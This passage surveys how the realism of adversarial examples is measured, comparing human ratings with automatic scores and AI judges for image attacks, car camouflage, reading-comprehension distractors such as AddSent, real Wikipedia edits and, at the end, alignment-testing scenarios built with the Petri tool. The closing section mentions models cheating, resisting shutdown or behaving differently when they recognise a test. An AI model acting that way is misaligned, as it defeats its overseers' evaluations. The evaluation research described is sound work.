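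Sample size doesn't explain everything, however. Without Fréchet distance, NCF would still lead the combined ranking, by 26 points to SemAdv's 20. Part of that lead comes from recall and coverage, which measure how much of the variety in the real photographs an attack reproduces. Without those two metrics as well, NCF and SemAdv would tie at 16 points each. Kernel distance, which also compares collections but was designed to avoid the small-sample error, has a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the human order, which could easily be chance with six attacks. The SCOOTER results are therefore poor evidence against DINOv2-based Fréchet distance in particular, but they give no reason to trust the other collection scores either.

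### Scores for single images

TOPIQ rates the quality of one image at a time by comparing it with its original, using features from a neural network. Fazlija and colleagues tested it and 14 other scores of this kind, including LPIPS, by correlating them with the average human rating of each altered image. TOPIQ was the most consistent and came first for four of the six attacks:

| Attack | Rank correlation of TOPIQ with human ratings | Ratings per image (approx.) |
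|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.459 | 9 |
| DiffAttack | 0.267 | 2 |
| ACA | 0.135 | 2 |
| NCF | 0.127 | 2 |
| AdvPP | 0.097 | 10 |
| cAdv | −0.057 | 3 |

Only the correlation for SemAdv exceeds 0.3. For most of the other attacks, the correlations are low partly because each image had only two or three ratings. Ratings for cAdv and NCF also varied little, because people rated most of those images near the bottom of the scale. Neither explanation applies to AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each and whose average rating was near the middle of the scale. An accurate score would be most useful for AdvPP, since its images are the hardest for people to judge.

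A more basic problem, which also arose with suspicious text, is that similarity scores compare an image with its original, while the raters judged each image without seeing the original. A red umbrella recoloured blue has changed a lot but may look real, whereas a slight smear across a face may look wrong at once.

### GPT-4o as a rater

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate all the photographs and altered images. It received written guidelines based on the participants' instructions, saw one image per request and returned only a number from −2 to +2. A rating counted as correct if it was positive for a real photograph or negative for an altered image.

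| Images | Correct | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 95.8% | 1.81 | 0.87 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o's ratings matched the human ranking of the six attacks more closely than Fréchet distance, kernel distance or TOPIQ did. The rank correlation between its average ratings and people's was 0.77. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with human raters.

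GPT-4o rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than not, whereas people leaned towards calling them modified. A researcher who relied only on GPT-4o would have concluded that AdvPP was close to passing as real. The model was more useful for rejecting attacks than for approving them, because people also did not believe the images were real for any of the four attacks it caught reliably. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a rough first check. These results are specific to GPT-4o. A newer model would need its own comparison with the human ratings, which are public along with the images.

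## Road scenes and generated test images: automatic validators built to stand in for people

Engineers who test driving software or image classifiers can generate thousands of images, too many for people to check one by one, so they build validators, programs that accept or reject each image automatically. Whether a validator can replace people depends partly on whether it is meant to judge recognisability, naturalness or validity.

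### Painted cars in a driving simulator

Some attacks alter a physical object instead of an image file, for example by painting a pattern on a car so that a detector misses it. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 such attacks and found 20 whose designers emphasised their natural or stealthy appearance. Eleven of the 20 papers reported no experiment to support this, and only five tested it on people.

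The Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset was designed to compare attacks under the same conditions. It contains 2,688 images of cars from a driving simulator. The cars have seven finishes: plain, an ordinary decorative paint job, and patterns from five published attacks. Each finish appears in every combination of two backgrounds, two light levels, eight vertical and four horizontal viewing angles, and three distances. The raters were 126 people from a university campus, who each judged 320 images. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Every image had ratings from at least ten people.

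Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. The plain cars fell a point short of the maximum, probably because the simulator itself looks artificial, so the 1.16-point gap is a better measure of MeshAdv's effect than its raw score.

Cars looked more natural from further away, in brighter light and from certain angles, and changing these viewing conditions raised ratings by up to 35 per cent. The background made no significant difference. Three of the attacks base their pattern on an ordinary picture, and replacing the usual picture with one of a cat raised their ratings by 5 to 8 per cent.

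The conditions also affected some attacks more than others. Overall, the UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack, but AdvCam looked more natural at some angles and at a distance of 10 metres. A study that uses only one camera position per car could therefore rank the attacks wrongly.

Images received lower ratings when people's gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that direct the gaze elsewhere. The correlation doesn't show that this would work, since an odd pattern might both attract attention and look unnatural. One attack in the dataset, DAS, was designed to escape attention, but people's gaze was no different for its images than for those from the other attacks.

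### Training a network on the ratings

Existing quality scores predicted the ratings poorly. SSIM, which compares an image with its original, was the best, with a rank correlation of 0.46. LPIPS, which had worked well for comparing small digital changes, reached 0.11. For eight scores that don't use the original, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.27.

Li and colleagues therefore trained their own, the Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) network. It uses the image classifier ResNet-50 to turn an image into a vector, then compares this vector with five learned vectors, one for each rating. It converts the five cosine similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and uses them to predict the average rating:

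predicted rating = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

Training reduces three errors at once. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and actual average ratings. The second is the mismatch between the five predicted probabilities and the share of people who chose each rating, which distinguishes an image everyone rated 3 from one that half rated 1 and half rated 5. The third is the mismatch between the parts of the image that most influenced the network and the parts people looked at.

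The next table gives rank correlations with human ratings, including ratings of 504 real photographs that the researchers collected separately.

| Score | Simulator images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS, trained on PAN | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-50, trained on PAN | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA (an existing quality network), trained on PAN | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |

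Most of DPA's advantage comes from the data. ResNet-50's correlation was only 0.11 without PAN and rose to 0.69 after training on it, before any of DPA's additions. On real photographs, DPA was only modestly better than SSIM, so part of what it learned seems to apply only to the simulator. DPA is still more practical outdoors because SSIM needs a matching picture of the unaltered car.

Some later studies still use human ratings. For *CNCA* (2024), a method of generating vehicle camouflage, a panel rated the naturalness of patterns made under different limits on how far the search could go. The average rating fell from 4.79 out of 5 under the tightest limit to 1.71 with no limit. The attack was strongest under the second-tightest limit, where the average was 3.54. Loosening the limit further made the camouflage less natural but no more effective.

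### Detecting unfamiliar images

Riccio and Tonella tested two validators designed to check whether images are recognisable, so their results don't show whether the images looked like real photographs.

Both validators use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. After training on the same images as the classifier under test, the autoencoder rebuilds similar images well and others usually less well. An autoencoder trained only on pale digits against black backgrounds, for example, will tend to lose the speckles from a speckled background. The difference between an image and its rebuilt version is called the reconstruction error, and a large error marks the image as unfamiliar.

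The two validators set their cut-offs differently:

- SelfOracle needs only ordinary images. It fits a curve, called a gamma distribution, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester then chooses what share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.
- DAIV also needs a collection of images that don't belong, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It measures how faithfully the autoencoder rebuilds both collections, tries many cut-offs, and keeps the one that separates them best according to a score combining precision and recall.

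Riccio and Tonella ran five image generators against classifiers of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects from ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside image-generating networks. DeepJanus edits the outline of a digit and redraws it, so it could not be used on ImageNet. Together, the five generators produced 1,080 images that the classifiers got wrong, all meant to show a 5 or a pizza.

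For the human check, two people from a pool of 220 crowdworkers looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the 166 images on which the two disagreed about whether the image was recognisable. These were probably among the hardest to judge, so the validators faced an easier test than they would in practice.

They report that the validators accepted 84 per cent of the generated images and agreed with people 78 per cent of the time. Both figures give the three tasks equal weight, although ImageNet supplied only 80 of the images. The published counts allow a calculation that weights every image equally:

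| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable images accepted | 603 of 819 | 712 of 819 |
| Unrecognisable images rejected | 40 of 95 | 29 of 95 |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.09 | 0.15 |

People recognised 90 per cent of these images, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often than either validator did. People recognised 216 of the 256 images that DAIV rejected. Measured by kappa, the validators' agreement with human judgement was only slightly better than chance, although Riccio and Tonella describe it as good.

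The validators failed in different ways on each task. DeepXplore often gave digits a background that wasn't fully black. DAIV accepted 10 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people recognised, and SelfOracle accepted 15. Both validators also accepted all 18 that people could not recognise. Some of DeepXplore's changes turned an image almost entirely white or black, and a nearly blank image is probably easy to rebuild.

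On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four incoherent ones from Sinvad. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet contains so many textures and edges that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost any image.

DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines. DAIV rejected all of these and SelfOracle rejected all but one, although people recognised 46 of the 76 outlines on which the human raters agreed. Rejecting the recognisable outlines was a mistake only because the aim was to judge recognisability. A validator of naturalness should reject them, because they don't look like photographs. Reconstruction error measures resemblance to the training images, which seems closer to naturalness than to recognisability, but nobody in this study rated naturalness.

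### Recognisable images with the wrong label

Even a perfect test of recognisability would accept images that had become recognisable as something else. The next table shows the share of recognisable images that kept their original label, according to the crowdworkers.

| Generator | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
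| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | – |

Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers. People found 90 per cent of them recognisable, but only 9 per cent of the recognisable ones still showed a 5, so some of the apparent failures were probably correct answers. A later study, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used 364 human assessors instead of automatic validators, because the validators do not detect changed labels.

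Changed labels are also more common among apparent failures than among generated images in general, so checking a random sample overstates how many of the failures are valid. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a system that alters images using language and diffusion models. People gave the correct label to 99.7 per cent of a random sample of 300 altered images, but judged only 82.7 per cent of the images that fooled the classifier to be valid.

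### Checking the feature that matters

A validator can be more accurate when it checks one well-defined feature. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used diffusion models to change the weather and scenery around a simulated road. Lane-keeping software depends on the shape of the road, so their validator marks the road pixels in the original and altered images and compares the two shapes. It accepts the altered image if the similarity is at least 0.9 out of 1.

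They showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The validator gave the same answer as people on 68 of these (78 per cent, the same as Riccio and Tonella's overall figure), but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. People judged the road to be different in 23 pairs, and the validator rejected 20 of them. It also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs that people judged to show the same road, which wastes time but doesn't create false failures.

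A road can keep its shape while the picture looks wrong, so Baresi and colleagues also asked people to rate the realism of accepted images, with real photographs and ordinary simulator images for comparison. One of their three methods, which edits the whole picture according to a written instruction, produced the images that looked least realistic but exposed the most driving failures. They suggest that the images' unrealistic appearance may have misled the driving software, in which case some of those failures might not occur on a real road.

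In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) tested 13 metrics on photographs of power-line equipment with synthetic rain, fog or snow. Two trained labellers rejected distorted or illogical images, and company experts then checked that the images still showed any equipment defects accurately. Reconstruction error correlated at only 0.02 with the resulting labels, although Ghobari and colleagues think an autoencoder designed for these images would have done better. SSIM reached 0.54, and a comparison of features inside an image network reached 0.78. On a public collection of tiny images, no metric had a correlation, positive or negative, stronger than 0.28.

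Their solution combines all 13 metrics and sends uncertain cases to a person. With people labelling 19.5 per cent of the power-line images, 96 per cent of all the labels were correct. For the tiny images, people had to label 48.8 per cent to reach the same accuracy. These figures count the human labels as correct. Among the images labelled automatically, about 95 per cent of the power-line labels and 92 per cent of the tiny-image labels were correct.

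### Similarity used as a measure of realism

Validators like this one need human labels for each new collection, whereas similarity scores need none, which makes them a tempting substitute. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, used two of them to measure the realism of images from their generator, ARGUS. It compresses an image and blends the result with a compressed image of another class:

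blend = (1 − λ) × original + λ × other image

A decoder turns the blend back into a picture. Duan and colleagues set λ to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and measured realism by SSIM and by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixel values. They also asked ten students to compare 140 altered images with their originals. The students ranked seven versions of each original from most to least similar and scored each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

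ARGUS got better scores than four older generators from both the students and the metrics, and its weakest blend got better scores than its stronger ones. This agreement supports using the metrics to rank the generators by similarity, but it is weaker evidence about realism because the students judged each image against its original.

The students didn't label the images either, although blending in another class could easily change the label. On one classifier of small colour images, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the error rate from 30 to 55 per cent, while average SSIM fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Some of the additional errors may be reasonable labels for images that had become ambiguous. Duan and colleagues left ImageNet out of the human test to keep the workload manageable, but the strongest blend had its lowest SSIM there, about 0.58.

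### A jury of vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept images and text, can judge an image against written criteria. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used three of these models to assess synthetic fog, rain, snow and darkness. They altered each of 40 clear-day photographs from a car-mounted camera with four generative models and two rule-based libraries, which apply fixed image filters.

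The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each saw the original and altered images together and accepted the altered one only if the new conditions looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. They also assessed 160 real photographs of bad weather or darkness, one at a time, only on whether the conditions looked real.

| Judge | Altered images accepted | Real photographs accepted |
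|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 99.4% |

No human raters took part. The only human judgements came from the weather labels on the real photographs, the researchers' own inspection of some examples, and ratings in an earlier study of general image editing. In that study, model scores typically correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.94, but Ruck and colleagues warn against assuming the same for weather effects.

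They report Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges. Percent agreement follows from the kappas and the acceptance rates:

| Judges | Kappa, altered | Agreement, altered | Kappa, real | Agreement, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4o | 0.69 | 88% | 0.19 | 91% |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.37 | 66% | 0.33 | 98% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.45 | 71% | 0.13 | 93% |

Ruck and colleagues attribute the low kappas on real photographs to differences in the judges' thresholds. More likely, the kappas are low mainly because the judges accepted nearly all of these photographs, which makes chance agreement very high. The disagreement over altered images is more informative. Gemini may have detected faults that the other two missed, or it may have rejected images that people would find convincing. Only human ratings of the same images could show which.

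Perfect agreement among the judges would not show that they agree with people. Suppose all three accept any winter scene with visible snowflakes and reject the rest. Their kappa would be 1, even if people rejected many of the accepted scenes because snow was falling inside a tunnel. Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of errors they share, and models trained on similar data may well share some. In the SCOOTER study, GPT-4o was much more lenient than people towards one attack.

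The jury's rankings are more dependable than its acceptance rates. The jury accepted 94.8 per cent of images from Qwen, the best generative model, and 26.3 per cent from the better rule-based library. The four generative models ranked in the same order whether Gemini judged alone or the other two judged without it. But Qwen's acceptance rate was 85.0 per cent with Gemini alone and 99.7 per cent with the other two. Ruck and colleagues therefore trust the scores for comparing methods, but not as absolute measures of quality.

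The judges accepted 92.5 per cent of Qwen's snow scenes and 91.7 per cent of real ones. The synthetic snow may have scored well because it was heavier, since light snowfall can be hard to see in a real photograph.

The judges rejected the rule-based libraries' images mostly because they looked artificial, whereas two-thirds of the Qwen images they rejected failed only because the scene had changed. In one case, Qwen added convincing fog but removed a car and a van. If a tester kept the original labels, software that correctly detected no van in the new image would fail the test.

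As a second measure, Ruck and colleagues compared each altered image's features with those of real photographs. For a night scene, they took its distance from the average real night photograph, allowing for how the features normally vary, and subtracted its distance from the average of all the bad-weather and night photographs. This measure rated some almost completely black images as closer to real night scenes than convincing images with street lights. The researchers inspected the largest disagreements between the two measures and agreed with the judges. This was the closest the study came to a human check, but it covered only selected examples.

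*VLTest* (2026), a system for testing vision-language models, uses a model as a judge in two steps. The judge first compares a generated input with the original and its known answer, and decides whether that answer still holds, the answer has changed or the input is meaningless. It isn't given the output of the model under test at this step, so the output can't influence the decision. It then checks whether that output is correct. This procedure looks for changed labels directly, which the autoencoders could not do. However, if the judge makes the same mistake about an image as the model under test, it may accept a wrong answer.

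## Reading comprehension: distracting passages, relevance scores and real edits

A reading-comprehension model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. An attack can leave the question unchanged and add a sentence to the passage or rewrite part of it. The altered passage may say something new, as long as the correct answer stays the same. People can check this fairly easily by answering the question themselves. Plausibility is harder to judge because it depends on whether an author would have put the sentence in that passage.

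### How to build a distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

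1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
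4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent adds each surviving version to the end of the paragraph in turn and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. A milder attack, AddOneSent, adds one of the versions at random without querying the model.

The crowdworkers checked the grammar and the answer, but nobody asked them whether the sentence belonged in the article. Jia and Liang also inspected 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model. Only one could be read as answering the question, and seven had minor grammatical errors. One of the seven was "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", which they listed because the verb doesn't agree with the subject.

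To test whether the sentences also misled people, they had three crowdworkers answer each question by copying words from the paragraph, and took the majority answer. They scored people and models by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Average F1 | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

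The human score for AddSent is misleadingly low because it takes the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, each shown to different people. If each group of three people made a careless mistake on 5 per cent of questions, at least one of five groups would make one on 23 per cent of them. On AddOneSent, which is a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points while the models lost 28.8. When AddSent made the four main models fail, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for people. This is good evidence that the examples were valid, but it doesn't show whether they were plausible.

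These scores come from models from 2017 and earlier. Jia and Liang also retrained one of them on unedited distractors, which raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, the score was only 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) applied a more general kind of adversarial training to BERT and got the best scores on these distractors, but mostly because the model had improved on ordinary questions.

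### What a relevance score measures

Both papers attribute the failures largely to the words that the distractor shares with the question. A simple relevance score measures the same thing. It gives rare words more weight, since a passage that contains "ABC" is more likely to be useful than one that contains "the":

weight of a word = log₁₀(passages in the collection / passages that contain the word)

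relevance = total weight of the question's words found in the sentence / total weight of all the question's words

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, also adjusts for repeated words and long passages. Newer systems often use a sentence encoder to turn the question and the passage into vectors, then compute the cosine similarity between them.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages. "ABC" occurs in 10 of them, so its weight is 3. "Division", "handles", "domestic", "television" and "distribution" each occur in 100, so each has a weight of 2. The question's total weight, leaving out "what", is 13. The table compares the distractor with two invented sentences from a paragraph about ABC's business.

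| Sentence | Weight found | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. | 8 | 0.62 |
| Selling programmes to American stations is the job of Disney–ABC Domestic Television. | 7 | 0.54 |
| The offices occupy a former riding stable. | 0 | 0 |

The distractor scores higher than the sentence that answers the question, yet no author would have written it there, because Central Park has no NBC division and the paragraph is about another company. The sentence about the riding stable scores zero, though encyclopaedia articles often contain asides of this kind. An encoder would probably score the stable sentence above zero because it is about a company's premises. It might not lower the distractor's score much, since encoders can rate a sentence as nearly identical to the original even when its meaning is reversed.

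A relevance score is more useful for predicting whether a distractor will work. AddSent was less effective on short questions, where changing one word leaves little in common with the original. Of the questions that one model still answered correctly, 32.7 per cent had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8 per cent of those it got wrong. An attack that ranks its candidates by relevance will therefore tend to find effective distractors, whether or not they are plausible. But shared words are only part of the explanation. In another test, Jia and Liang added ten common English words, chosen by a search that did not deliberately draw on the question. This gibberish still cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 46.1.

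### Wrong answers that may be right

Distractors are the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. They leave the passage unchanged but have to meet similar requirements, since each should look believable without being correct. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) fine-tuned a large language model to write distractors. Human evaluators rated the options for 700 questions, 100 from each of seven kinds of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings included coherence, meaning relevance to the passage and the question.

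| Task | Fluency | Coherence | Distracting ability | Incorrectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 4.98 | 4.54 | 4.42 | 4.81 |
| Summarisation | 4.96 | 4.49 | 4.07 | 4.15 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4.97 | 4.38 | 4.06 | 3.76 |

The main fault was that some "wrong" options were right, and fluency didn't reveal this because it was almost perfect everywhere. For example, one question asked what might happen after a student forgot to do her assignment. The official answer was that she made up an excuse, but one of the options marked wrong was "She got in trouble."

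Byun and Choi also proposed two automatic tests. They replaced the wrong options in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and checked whether 21 models kept the same ranking. The rank correlation was 0.99, but the models' accuracy ranged from chance to about 80 per cent, so almost any sensible set of options would preserve most of that order.

The second test measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the four options:

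entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

Entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 2, when all four options are equally likely. Byun and Choi treat entropy similar to that of the original exam as evidence that the new options are plausible. But entropy also rises when an option is correct by accident. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 97 per cent and each wrong one 1 per cent, the entropy is 0.24. If two options are right and it gives each 50 per cent, the entropy is 1. A high value can therefore indicate either a good distractor or a question with more than one correct answer. The human ratings could have separated the two cases, but they covered different questions from the automatic tests.

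The study compared an LLM judge, GPT-4o, with people, and the judge did poorly. It gave a score of 1 or 2 to the options for 123 of the 700 questions. In 32 of those cases, it lowered the score because the options were incorrect, although they were meant to be. Its coherence scores also differed from people's. Rewording the instructions, rating incorrectness separately and switching to OpenAI's o1 model did not fix the problem, so Byun and Choi relied on the human ratings.

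### Documents that point to the wrong forecast

*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can search a library of documents for information that helps forecast a series of numbers. For each of 279 tasks, a language model wrote 25 distractors. In one task about claims for unemployment benefit, the series starts in 2022 and rising interest rates partly explain it. One distractor describes a similar rise in rates but dates it to 2015 and 2016. A relevance score would hardly separate this distractor from a document about the relevant rise. The similarity is deliberate, because the agent is supposed to check the dates.

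Another language model judged the distractors by four criteria:

- Realism: the document looks like something from the real world, with a suitable source, tone and format.
- Relevance: it stays close to the task's subject or setting.
- Distinguishability: it does not restate or support the true explanation.
- Type: it misleads in the intended way, for example by describing the wrong period.

If a set of distractors failed, the system generated it again, up to five times.

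Before using their judges, Tang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with people's. Seven reviewers marked material from 12 trial tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, producing 117 records across four stages of generation. The researchers revised each judge's instructions until it was at least as strict as the majority of reviewers. In nearly all comparable cases, the final judges either agreed with the reviewers or were stricter.

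This procedure guards against a lenient judge, but a judge that rejected everything would also pass. The reviewers decided whether a document was acceptable overall, so their verdicts don't show whether they and the judge assessed realism the same way. Because the researchers adjusted the instructions to fit these examples, agreement on new documents may be lower.

A separate audit checked whether an agent could find an explicit reason to reject each distractor. Automatic rules confirmed this for 6,583 of the 6,975, a stricter check confirmed it for another 386, and people confirmed it for the last six. Even so, more than 70 per cent of most agents' citations were to distractors, and the best agent, OpenAI's Codex, avoided only 42.3 per cent of the distractors. One forecaster's average error rose from 0.341 without any documents to 0.649 with evidence collected by one of the weaker agents.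 Distracting text was still a problem for systems tested in 2026, at least in a synthetic library where distractors outnumber useful documents two to one.

### Changes that editors really made

Another approach is to use edits that people have already made, so that nobody has to judge whether they could occur. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, took passages from reading-comprehension tests and looked them up in Wikipedia's revision history. Where an editor had changed a passage, the researchers replaced it with the next version and left the questions and answers unchanged. They kept an edited passage only if it still contained the wording of the answer to at least one question.

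Most edits did little harm. The next table shows the relative loss of accuracy on two versions of SQuAD, the second of which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The first row covers 16 BERT-type models on all the edited passages. The other rows cover generative models on smaller "challenge" sets, which the researchers selected because BERT-type models had failed on them.

| Models and passages | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
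|---|---|---|
| BERT-type models, all edits | 0.2–1.0% | 0.4–1.5% |
| 22 generative models, challenge sets | 6.4–16.7% | 4.4–28.3% |
| GPT-4o (one of the 22), challenge sets | 7.8% | 6.2% |

Wu and colleagues call the losses in the first row negligible. The losses on the challenge sets show that newer models share some of the older models' weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often an edit makes a model fail, because the selection removed every question on which no BERT-type model had failed. The selection also tested each pair of versions in both directions and kept the direction that caused more failures. Both texts are real, but the "edited" passage may sometimes be the older one.

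To see what made an edit harmful, the researchers compared 210 pairs of passages on which at least one BERT-type model went from right to wrong with pairs on which every model stayed right. Harmful edits more often changed the sentence containing the answer, which was unchanged in 71.5 per cent of the harmless cases but in only 34.5 per cent of the harmful ones. The purpose of the edit made less difference. Corrections of grammar and style were the most common type among the failures, and some vandalism even helped a model to answer correctly. The size of the edit did not predict failure either.

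This may be partly because people wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the original paragraph, and often reused its wording. Jia and Liang found that models did better when the question and the paragraph shared a phrase. An editor who improves the answer sentence may remove such a phrase without making the passage harder for people to understand.

### Whose fault was the failure?

An edit can also remove the information needed to answer the question. To check for this, two annotators answered the questions for the 210 failures using only the edited passages, and a third settled the cases where only one was right. Cohen's kappa for the first two was 0.77. The annotators found the correct answer in 86 per cent of the cases, or about 181, so missing information doesn't explain the model's errors in those cases.

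The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the remaining 14 per cent are probably mistakes that people also make occasionally on unaltered text, as Jia and Liang's crowdworkers did. The annotators did not answer the same questions from the original passages, so the number of such mistakes is unknown.

That check covered only SQuAD 2.0, and Wu and colleagues found larger losses on some other tests. Across 13 generative models, the average loss was 4.7 per cent on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 22.2 per cent on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. The DROP result needs its own human check. If an editor corrects a football score, the right answer to "How many points did they win by?" may change while the old answer still appears elsewhere in the passage, in which case a model that subtracts correctly would be marked wrong.

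Training on real edits reduced the damage. For DistilBERT, the weakest model tested, the drop in F1 on the first challenge set shrank from 32.4 to 18.2 per cent. Its F1 on the edited passages rose from 47.6 to 51.9, but its F1 on the originals fell from 70.5 to 63.4, so most of the apparent gain in robustness came from doing worse on the originals. The researchers had also selected these questions because models like this one had failed on them, so a retrained model would probably do a little better on the edited versions by chance. Training on artificial changes, such as swapped letters and deleted words, also helped, sometimes more than training on real edits. Realism may therefore matter less in training data than in test data.

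### A distractor from a real editor

One edit in the first challenge set accidentally added the kind of distractor that AddSent adds deliberately. The passage listed business leaders who had studied at the University of Chicago, and the question asked which Goldman Sachs CEO was among them. The answer was Jon Corzine. An editor added more names, including Jon Winkelreid, described as the CEO of TPG Group and a former COO of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 switched their answer to Winkelreid.

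The new phrase contains "Goldman", "Sachs" and "CEO", so it would get as high a word-based relevance score as the phrase about Corzine. The sentence about NBC and Central Park also scored highly, but it is entirely plausible because a person wrote it for that passage. A distractor can therefore get a high relevance score whether or not it is plausible.

Real edits prove that a change can occur, which raters cannot establish by reading the text. They are weaker evidence of how often it occurs. Wu and colleagues took one edited version of each passage, regardless of how long it had stayed online, so vandalism removed within minutes could count as much as a correction that lasted for years. Their method also works only for tests based on Wikipedia, though it could be adapted to other archives that keep a revision history.

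The editors were not trying to fool anyone, either. AddOneSent reduced the F1 of 2017 models by an average of 38 per cent, whereas the full set of real edits reduced the F1 of BERT-type models by at most 1.5 per cent. Part of this gap may be because the later models were more robust. Anyone who wants to mislead a system that reads public web pages can write a sentence to do so, and an average over past edits will understate that risk. If there is no attacker, the small loss on the full set is the better guide. The challenge sets fall between AddOneSent and the full set of edits. They consist of real text and cause real failures, but their failure rates are informative only alongside the result for the full set.

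## Simulated conversations for alignment testing: human ratings and model judges

Alignment tests check whether an AI system behaves as people intend when it has an opportunity not to, for example when it could cheat on a task or resist being shut down. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary use, so researchers write scenarios that create them. These scenarios are also adversarial examples, because they are designed to make a model fail. If a scenario looks odd, the model may recognise it as a test and behave differently as a result, whereas an odd-looking review can still fool a sentiment classifier.

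### How Petri tests a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source testing tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of the situation and behaviour to test. One language model, the auditor, then acts out the situation for another, the target. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), sends it messages as the user and invents tools for it. When the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Afterwards, an LLM judge scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

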